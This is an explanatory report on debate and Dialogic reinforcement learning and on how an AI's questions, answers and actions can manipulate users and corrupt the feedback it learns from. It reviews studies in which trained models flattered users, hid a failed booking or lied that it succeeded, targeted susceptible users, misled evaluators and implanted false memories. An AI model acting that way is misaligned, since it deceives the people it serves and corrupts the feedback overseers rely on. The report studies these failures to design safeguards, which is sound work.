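# Debate and Dialogic Reinforcement Learning: Keeping an AI's Questions and Answers from Manipulating the User

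## Background: how an AI's question can change the answer it receives

Debate and Dialogic reinforcement learning (Dialogic RL) are two designs proposed in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Both depend on what people tell the AI. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing claims and a judge decides which side was right. In Dialogic RL, an AI learns what a person values and believes by asking formal questions, each with an explanation in plain language. Both designs have to account for the system's influence on the replies it learns from, since it chooses the questions and supplies much of the information people use to answer them.

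Suppose a retired woman asks an AI assistant to invest her savings, and the assistant has to find out how much risk she will accept. If it asks how much of the money she could bear to lose in a bad year, she thinks of her rent and says she wants nearly all of it in a savings account and government bonds. If it asks how much growth she is prepared to miss by leaving the money in the bank, she thinks of rising prices and says she would rather hold shares. Her income, health and expenses are the same either way, and neither question contains a false statement. Yet the assistant would invest her money differently depending on which question it asked, and her answer would justify its choice in both cases.

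Doctors face a real version of this problem. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), patients appear more likely to choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures give the same information. Some writers defend such framing because a doctor must give the figure one way or the other. An assistant must likewise choose some wording for its question. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crowding to knock a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

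For the assistant, the comparison draws attention to why a wording was chosen. A designer might choose the question about growth because it is clear, while training might arrive at the same question because it tends to bring replies that score well. One such question may do no harm, but a process that selects questions by the replies they produce will keep finding wordings that push users toward the replies it rewards.

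### Learning from a person's replies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes something, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule that determines the next action, or the probability of each possible action, from everything the system has observed and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count. The savings assistant's actions include sentences as well as trades, so its choice of question is part of its policy and is shaped by training.

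The rules of a board game define the reward, but no formula measures how well an investment plan serves a particular retired woman, so designers turn to people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as having two stages. Designers first fit a reward function to people's feedback, as a stand-in for their preferences, and then train the AI to maximise that function. Dialogic RL instead treats a user's replies as evidence about what the user values and believes, and the AI works out from that evidence what to pursue. In both cases, the system's behaviour depends on what people said in response to it.

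The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning treats the user as part of the environment that produces observations and rewards. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jaques argues that current safety training for large language models treats users as a static environment, even though they change over time and adapt to what the model does.

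In this report, the user is the person whose wishes and beliefs the AI is meant to serve. A query, or question, is anything the AI puts to a person to get a response it will use, including a request to approve a draft plan. The judge is the person or model that decides which side of a debate was right. One person can be both user and judge. For example, the retired woman might listen to one assistant argue for bonds and another for shares, and then decide between them.

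### Three channels of influence

An AI can influence a user's replies through the questions it asks, the answers it gives to the user's own questions, and its actions in the world. The two wordings of the question about risk belong to the question channel. The answer channel involves questions the woman asks, such as how shares have done in the past. If the assistant accurately describes one excellent decade, she may feel bolder when it next asks about risk, so even an accurate answer can be unsafe. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed Dialogic RL, worries that a user who asks about a possible future could receive a detailed description containing something that impairs the user's judgement.

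Through the action channel, an assistant can change the user's answer without words. Suppose the assistant puts a small part of the woman's savings into shares, and they rise in value over the next month. When it asks again how much risk she will accept, she gives a different answer because she has seen her balance rise.

A protection for one channel may not protect another. A rule that limits which questions the assistant may ask doesn't stop it from buying the shares. An opponent who points out what a statement left out can correct the story of the excellent decade, but has much less to point out once the balance on the screen has gone up. The channels also interact. An answer given on Monday can affect how the user answers a question on Friday, and someone who inspected only Friday's question would find nothing wrong with it.

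### What counts as manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation, for people or for machines. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions draw on, without proposing a definition of their own. An incentive exists if influencing the person raises the system's training reward. Intent is present if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Harm, on one account they cite, means that the person would have been better off on balance without the action.

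Philosophers have mostly looked for simpler definitions of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that it is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. Noggle's account, also influential, treats manipulation as trickery. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which rejects Noggle's account, summarizes it as the view that a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion, for example by making them more afraid than the danger warrants.

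Three things the savings assistant might do show where these definitions differ. It might remind the woman, before she replies, that she mentioned a costly roof repair due next spring. It might ask a leading question, such as "Surely you don't want to watch inflation eat away a lifetime's work?" Or it might give her four accurate reasons for holding shares without mentioning that share prices could be low when she has to pay for the roof.

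The reminder is clearly not manipulation on any of these accounts, even if it changes her answer from shares to bonds. She can see what the assistant is doing and why the fact matters, and she violates no norm of belief by taking it into account. The size of an effect is therefore a poor sign of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue against classing all intentional influence as manipulative. Such a rule would cover a system that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more, but that system would be useless if it had no influence.

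The accounts begin to disagree about the leading question. The hidden-influence account fits the subtler version, the question about missed growth, because few people notice how a frame steers them. It fits the blunt question about a lifetime's work badly, since the woman may well feel the push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to overlook but which most people would still call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. On their view, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. Neither seems to describe the woman's position well. She may recognise the appeal to fear, dislike it, and find her reply shifting anyway, although nobody has taken any option away from her.

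Intent and harm are harder still to establish for a question. Carroll and colleagues report a test of intent by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected no better result from any of them, given its own world model and utility function. To apply this test to the leading question, an investigator would need to examine the assistant's world model, which is implicit in a language model and hard to access. The harm test requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but there is no neutral question whose answer could serve as the baseline. If the assistant had asked nothing, the woman would not have replied, and if it had asked something else, her reply would have depended on that question.

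The trickery account handles the blunt question better, because it can classify an open appeal to exaggerated fear as manipulation. It is harder to apply here because it refers to what the manipulator thinks the norms are, and it is unclear what would determine that for a system whose training merely favoured whatever wording scored well.

The one-sided argument is the hardest of the three cases. Everything in it is true and the woman uses her reason fully in weighing it, so an account on which manipulation bypasses reason would not count it as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless include telling the truth among the means of manipulation. For example, someone who does not want you to board a plane can tell you about real plane crashes. On the hidden-influence account, the verdict depends on whether one looks at the reasons the woman is given, which she can see, or at what was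 left out, which she can't. Much also depends on how she understands the list. If she thinks it is a sales pitch, she will look for the other side herself, but if she thinks her own assistant has told her everything important, the list persuades her partly through that mistaken belief.

For judging debate and Dialogic RL, a workable definition of manipulation is influencing a person's answer by means other than giving relevant and accurate reasons. By this definition, the reminder is not manipulative. Both versions of the leading question are manipulative to the extent that their wording, rather than a new reason, changes the reply. The one-sided argument is manipulative to the extent that it persuades by falsely seeming complete, but not to the extent that the person is persuaded by its four reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar distinction between manipulation,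 which exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates.

People can apply this definition without examining the AI's internals or settling what is good for the user. But it also covers influences that many people would excuse, such as a warm tone of voice, or the graphic pictures of smokers' lungs that Carroll and colleagues would hesitate to call manipulative. That breadth is tolerable for a system whose next step depends on the user's reply, because a friendly tone that makes the woman agree to more risk has distorted the assistant's information about her, whether or not anyone would blame the assistant for it.

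### Corruption

The distortion of information has its own name. Corruption is a state in which the user's answers no longer carry the information that the AI's design assumes they carry. Let θ stand for the woman's real tolerance for risk, q for the question and a for her reply. The design contains some assumption about how likely each reply is at each level of tolerance, written P(a | θ, q). The assistant updates its opinion of θ by Bayes' rule:

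P(θ | a, q) ∝ P(a | θ, q) · P(θ)

Suppose cautious and bold users alike answer "shares" to the question about missed growth. The true value of P(a | θ, q) is then the same for every θ, so the assistant can learn nothing about the user from the reply. An assistant designed to assume that only bold users say "shares" will become confident that the woman is bold. If the wording instead makes users more likely to say "shares" by a known amount, and the design accounts for this, the assistant can still learn something true from her reply and there is no corruption. Whether a state is corrupt therefore depends on both the user and the design.

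Manipulation is a kind of influence and corruption is a condition of the source, so either can occur without the other. A fever, a fraudster on the phone or a grandson typing in her place could corrupt the woman's answers without any manipulation by the assistant. The assistant might also manipulate her without corrupting her answers, for example by flattering her into an honest admission she had meant to avoid. The flattery is manipulation by the definition above, but the admission is accurate and the assistant learns what it was supposed to learn.

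Kosoy uses "corruption" broadly, to cover processes that manipulate the user or otherwise damage the AI's ability to get reliable information from the user. In Dialogic RL, the AI's model of the world includes corruption alongside observations, actions and rewards. Her starkest example, from work on a related scheme, is a person whose brain has been scrambled so that it gives high rewards. She accepts that a sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupted states is a simplification, and that real corruption probably comes in degrees.

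Corruption is hard to repair within the conversation. The assistant could ask the woman whether something has swayed her, but she would answer in the same state of mind as she answered the other questions. Carroll and colleagues add that asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may itself incline them to say yes. Designers therefore have reason to prevent corruption.

### Where the two proposals come from

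*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, addresses a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks for a system to imitate. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot with an unfamiliar body do a backflip, but they can recognise when these are done well, so their ratings can guide training. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. For these cases, the paper proposes training two AI agents against each other in a game that an agent wins by convincing a human judge. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

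In the basic debate game, the question comes from outside and the agents compete over the answer. Debate in this form therefore applies most directly to the answer channel and needs some adaptation to protect the question channel. More recent research on debate includes *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of learning agents, described Dialogic RL in an informal note on an online forum. She also presented it on 17 August 2020 at the AI Safety Discussion Days, a series of online meetings, and in her abstract she called it a "draft proposal for an end-to-end solution of the AI alignment problem." In her scheme, the AI asks the user formal questions with explanations that the user may reject. It also limits how hard it searches for a question, and it produces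 counter-arguments to its own explanations.

Dialogic reinforcement learning borrows counter-arguments from debate to address the problem of one-sided argument. In discussing an earlier scheme, Kosoy had considered restricting an AI to explanations that a human adviser could have written. She judged this insufficient by itself, because the AI could still present every argument for its position that the adviser might think of, and none of the arguments against it.

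## Why feedback rewards manipulation, and how far questions move people

Suppose the savings assistant offers the retired woman two plans. Plan A keeps nearly all of her money in a savings account and government bonds, and plan B puts most of it into shares. The assistant asks which she prefers, carries out her choice and receives a reward for the result. The scoring favours growth, so its average reward is 0.5 when she picks A and 1 when she picks B.

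When the assistant words its question neutrally, 30% of users like her answer "B". When it asks about the growth they would miss by leaving money in the bank, 60% do. If p is the probability of a "B", the expected reward is

0.5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 0.5 + 0.5p

This comes to 0.65 for the neutral question and 0.80 for the leading one. The users' interests are the same in both cases, so the assistant gains 0.15 from the wording alone.

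The effect on users depends on how accurate the neutral replies were. If they were accurate, plan B suits 30% of these people, so when 60% choose it, at least 30% of the group end up with a plan that doesn't suit them. The reward does not include that loss. It also favors manipulation only toward plan B. A question that frightened people into plan A would be just as manipulative, but it would earn less than the neutral question, so training would discard it.

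The assistant can learn to prefer the leading question by trial and error, without understanding why it gets more reward. If it tried each wording on a hundred users, the difference in average reward would already be clearly distinguishable from chance. A designer could penalise leading questions, but the penalty would have to exceed 0.15, and someone would have to recognise which questions were leading. Giving both plans the same reward would remove the incentive completely in this example, but with thousands of possible answers, the designer would have to equalise the reward the assistant could get after every one.

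### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out which ways of learning from people have this defect. Their agent learns its reward function while acting on it, so it can also optimise the feedback that determines what it pursues. They assume the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, including how likely each reply is after each question.

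Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed, and let R be a candidate reward function, which assigns a number to each history. A learning process, ρ, gives the probability of each candidate once the history is complete, P(R | h, ρ). Averaging the candidates by these probabilities gives

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

The process is unriggable if, from any point onward, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable. In the savings example, the neutral question leads on average to 0.7R_A + 0.3R_B, where R_A and R_B are the reward functions for the two plans, and the leading question leads to 0.4R_A + 0.6R_B. The averages differ, so the assistant's learning process is riggable.

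Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition: the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent can discover it but can't alter it. Let μ be a possible environment and ξ the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

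P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's questions can change the factor P(μ | h, ξ), because the agent learns more about which environment it is in from a reply, but the questions don't affect P(R | η, μ). Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, since an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect evidence to shift those beliefs in a direction it chooses.

The paper's running example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine and lets one parent decide for him. Bankers succeed more easily, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether asking a parent is a sound way to learn depends on what the child believes about his parents. If he is sure that they agree but doesn't know which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent reveals the answer. The process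 is riggable if he knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", because he can then determine his career by choosing which parent to ask.

A child who considers all four combinations of his parents' replies equally likely expects an even mixture of banking and medicine whichever parent he asks, so he can't rig the result on average. But the process is still influenceable. If his mother would say banking and his father would say medicine, his choice of whom to ask determines which career is right, so he can't be learning a fixed fact about that world.

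Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this weaker kind of influence matters. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win by its own side. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win rather than a black win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

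Riggable learning can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point under either reward function if he asks his mother, and he knows she will say "banker" and his father "doctor". He still asks his mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 he would get after asking his father. Yet if he had asked his father, he would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function. He accepts a lower score under both functions so that he can adopt the one that gives him more reward. The paper proves that every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions. By the same logic, the savings assistant would accept any penalty below 0.15 to ask its leading question.

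The researchers also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. An agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square, and it can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody considers the two careers equally likely, so it values the money at about 5. If both parents would say "doctor", asking either one leaves the agent with a goal worth 1, so it does better taking the money without asking. If the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", it learns nothing by asking her, but it still gains because her reply raises the value of the money from 5 to 10.

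Both habits would be easy to miss in an assistant. If it expected the woman to choose bonds, it could gain by not raising the subject, and someone checking its questions for loaded wording would find nothing wrong. If she had just sounded willing to take risks, it could gain by asking her to confirm that.

The paper's remedy is to tie the reward function to a reply that the agent can't affect. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own goal there. If it is told to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that goal by doing so. The same construction works for any default policy, and it makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The savings assistant could therefore aim for the plan that the woman would have chosen after a particular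 standard question. It could still ask about missed growth, but her reply would matter only as evidence of how she would have answered the standard question.

This removes the assistant's reason to steer her, but it leaves two tasks that are assumed to be done in the mathematics. The designers have to pick the standard question, although every wording favours some answers over others, and the assistant has to estimate a reply that nobody will ever give. If its estimate of how people respond to questions is wrong, it can learn the wrong thing even with no reason to steer her.

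### How training finds the leading question

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of how training strengthens a tendency that people's feedback favours. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In their analysis, training starts from a base model and raises the probability of responses that score well:

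π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

The paper proves that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight e^(βr) among the base model's responses, where r is the learned reward for a response to a given prompt and β is the strength of the optimisation. When optimisation is weak, sycophancy grows if responses that agree with a user's false belief receive a higher average reward than responses that correct it.

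The formula also applies to the wording of a question. Suppose the savings assistant, before training, asks the leading question 10% of the time and the neutral question otherwise. The leading question earns 0.15 more reward, so training multiplies the odds of asking it by e^(0.15β). The assistant then asks it 33% of the time at β = 10, 69% at β = 20, and 91% at β = 30.

Much the same happens without further training if the assistant drafts several questions and sends the one with the highest predicted reward. If each draft has a 10% chance of being a leading question, the chance of at least one among 16 drafts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and the assistant will send a leading question whenever the drafts include one. Shapira and colleagues show that this kind of selection favours any trait overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses.

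Optimisation of this kind amplifies behaviour that the base model already shows. If the base model almost never or almost always agrees with false beliefs, training can change that rate only slightly. In preference training, the tilt comes from human raters who favour agreement. The savings assistant's tilt arises without such raters, from the different rewards for the two plans. In computational experiments, the researchers found that reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. This requires measuring whether a response agrees with the user. A version for questions would require measuring how leading each question is, which is much harder.

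Better learning algorithms don't help by themselves. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns from biased evaluators and never sees the true reward. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. If the evaluators prefer an action that is worse by an amount Δ, an algorithm that learns their preferences efficiently has a true regret over T steps of at least

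T · Δ − O(√(T ln T))

The subtracted term grows more slowly than T, so in the long run the agent loses about Δ per step. It makes the wrong choice more reliably as it gets better at learning what the evaluators reward.

The two researchers propose occasional checks against facts or safety rules that the agent can verify. After each check, the agent gives less weight to evaluators whose feedback conflicted with the result. They prove that this works even when most evaluators are biased, provided that the truthful ones agree better with the checks. The approach helps the savings assistant less, because it learns from one woman and has nobody else to trust instead. The assistant's own questions also bias her replies, whereas these evaluators are already biased before the agent consults them.

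### Language models trained on user feedback

The closest experimental test is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, then trained it towards responses with good ratings and away from responses with bad ones. They used four settings and 128,000 opening situations.

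In one setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it. In another, they asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views. In a third, they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers concede that this third setting is unrealistic.

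The remaining setting is the most relevant to questions. The user wants a ticket, but the model's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a bad rating if the model admits the error, and training produced three ways to avoid admitting it. The model told users that the booking had succeeded, or it raised doubts about the trip, asking for example "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more information. A doubt about the weather contains no false statement, and a request for more details looks diligent, but both delay when the user learns of the error.

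The researchers then tried using another model to remove training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Harmful behaviour also did not require many susceptible users. In the setting about harmful habits, the researchers repeated the training with only 2% of users inclined to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and gave bad advice only to them. It made little difference whether that information described them as gullible. The savings assistant could therefore look fine on average across all users while talking only about inflation to the few who respond strongly to it.

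Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Making ordinary safety data up to 75% of the training mix improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant's explanation of why it asked a question may therefore be no more trustworthy than the question itself.

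These users were language models following prompts, so the experiment can't show how often real people give feedback of this kind. The effect also appeared in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show much additional harm, so the results cover steering within one or two exchanges, not slower influence.

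In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used feedback from real users, the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live comparison, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% over the baseline with a small weight on hearts, and by 28% with a weight three times as large. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

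Scores for helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell for both versions. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When the training pushed too hard, the model began to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye attracts hearts without improving the answer before it. This effect is mild, and many users may have liked the new tone, but the system raised its score the same way as in the savings example, by prompting the response that the score counted.

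Larger failures have reached the public. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, cites this as evidence that sycophancy is not an edge case. It also cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' increasingly detached beliefs even when the users themselves had expressed fear or doubt.

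El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in messages to simulated audiences. They optimised language models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The messages were one-way, so the results apply to what an assistant tells people and only indirectly to what it asks them.

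### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known and most contested experiment on this subject with human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

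After training, people approved the models' outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and 14.3 points in programming, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. According to evaluators' comments, the trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the story. The researchers presented this as an unintended side effect of ordinary RLHF.

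Other researchers later examined the code and concluded that the training was far from ordinary. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each during training, so in most cases it couldn't have found the right answer. The reward model received none of the story and could only judge whether an argument sounded good. Under those conditions, a model has little to learn except how to make a guess sound convincing. In the re-run, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

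The critics then repeated the training for one of the two reward models. They gave both the trained model and the reward model the full stories, used a newer model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other reading experiment. For programming, they only checked the data and found that the training code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The paper's first author replied that such truncation is common and that people with limited time can't check long texts either.

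The critics have the stronger argument about standard RLHF, because the experiment doesn't show that a model with access to the facts will learn to mislead when honest answers would score well. The human results show something narrower, which is that people accepted more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded plausible arguments that nobody checked against the facts. An AI asking about someone's values is often in a similar position, because there is no text to compare the answer with. But arguments misled these evaluators, and the experiment did not test questions.

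### What leading questions do to memory

Psychologists have studied leading questions mainly in eyewitnesses, whose answers can be checked against a film of the event. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and estimated how fast the cars had been going. Their estimates differed markedly depending on whether the question said the cars had "collided", "bumped", "contacted" or "hit" each other, as *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Everyone had seen the accident, so the verb affected how they reported something they already knew.

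Chan's team, which included Loftus, tested how an AI's questions affect people's memory. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car. The robbers had arrived on foot, so anyone who answered yes or no accepted the false detail that they had a car.

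Each participant got the questions from an online form, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that used a language model. The language model had instructions to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said there was a camera, the chatbot told them they were right, mentioned the robbers' vehicle again and praised their attention to detail. Everyone took the memory test afterwards and again a week later. The figures are the average share of the five suggested details that people falsely remembered.

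| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form best isolates the effect of the questions. It doubled the rate of false memories, adding 10.8 percentage points. Asking the same questions in a scripted chat added another 5.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model's replies added 9.6 more, but they confirmed and embellished wrong answers, so this increase came from what the chatbot told people. The 36.4% false-memory rate for AI interviews therefore overstates the effect of the questions alone.

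A week later, the false memories from the language model's interviews had not faded. The gap with the control group narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4 because the control group's memories got worse. People who had talked to that chatbot also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group. So waiting a few days and asking again is a poor way to check an answer that an earlier question may have distorted.

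The order of questions may matter as well as the wording. The savings assistant could ask the woman what groceries cost ten years ago and then ask, in neutral terms, how much risk she will accept. Chan and colleagues gave the same 25 questions to every group that answered questions, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the effect depends on their order.

A larger difference is that these experiments measured what people remembered about an event, while the assistant's question in the savings example is about how much risk a woman will accept. Her preference might be harder to shift than the memory of a car in a silent video, because she has lived with her own caution for decades. It might also be easier to shift, because she may never have settled on an answer and has no recording to check it against. If the leading question raised the share of "B" replies by 10.8 points instead of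 30, the assistant's expected reward would rise from 0.65 to 0.704. The incentive would be about a third as large, but training would still favour the leading question.

### How persuasive AI is when it argues

Researchers have measured the effect of arguments much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

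The AI systems moved people about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many returned for two more sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, and they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

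The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

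These systems had instructions to persuade, so the experiments measure what AI can do, not what it would do unprompted. The training experiments address what it would do unprompted, and the two sets of results are more worrying together than either is alone. If feedback rewards an assistant for moving people towards shares, the assistant already has an effective way to do it, which is to rapidly produce many claims that the user can't check.

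Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. But people may act before the effect fades, as the fourth experiment, on donations, shows. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new donation, but participants had already made the first one. Similarly, the retired woman might regain her caution by the spring, after the assistant has moved her savings.

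The study provides little evidence about questions. In 71% of conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But open questions were only one of the three approaches grouped together, and the persuaders chose their own approach. The result is also not evidence that leading questions are weak, because an open question that invites someone to reflect is very different from one that presupposes a car that was never there.

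## Dialogic reinforcement learning: asking explained formal questions

Kosoy's Dialogic RL lets the user object to a false detail in a question before answering, which people who were asked misleading questions in the memory experiment could not do. The AI states each question in a precise formal language, F, and attaches an annotation that explains the question in plain language. The user decides whether to accept the explanation before answering.

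The AI has a formal model, M, of the world as the AI encounters it. M covers the AI's observations and actions, the user's values, and any process that could manipulate the user or make the user's answers unreliable. The AI forms a question about something in M, such as the probability that a sentence is true or the expected value of a quantity, and writes the annotation explaining it. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation. If the annotation is correct, the user answers the question or declines to answer. The AI then updates its beliefs about the user and chooses what to ask or do next, repeating these steps for as long as it runs.

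The AI also acts between questions. At first it follows a baseline policy that the designers assume to be safe, which for the savings assistant could mean leaving the money where it is. Later it departs from the baseline, using what it has learned from the replies and its own observations. Kosoy leaves open how M represents values. The reward could depend only on what the AI observes, or also on facts it can't observe directly, such as whether the retired woman is really at ease.

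### One question from start to finish

Suppose the assistant needs to know how the woman expects to fare under plan B, which puts most of her savings into shares. She and the assistant have already agreed on a score, U, for the next ten years of her life. A score of 0 means ten years of going without things she needs, and 100 means ten years free of money worries. Let π_B be the policy of following plan B, and let C be the event that something corrupts her judgement during those years. The formal question is

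E[U | π_B, not C] = ?

The question is what average score she expects if the assistant follows plan B and her judgement stays sound. Without the second condition, a future in which a salesman had talked her into being happy with a bad investment could count as good.

An honest annotation might read: "Suppose I put most of your savings into shares. On the scale we agreed, what score do you expect for your next ten years? Count everything that matters to you, including worry and the chance of having to sell shares cheaply to pay for the roof. Leave out any future in which someone has tricked you into feeling content." The assistant must also convince her that the annotation matches the formal question, so it would explain which phrase stands for which symbol.

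A deceptive annotation might read: "Suppose I put most of your savings into shares. From 0 to 100, how well do you expect them to grow over the next ten years?" Nothing in it is false, and it would be a sensible question in another conversation, but it is about her money when the formal question is about her life.

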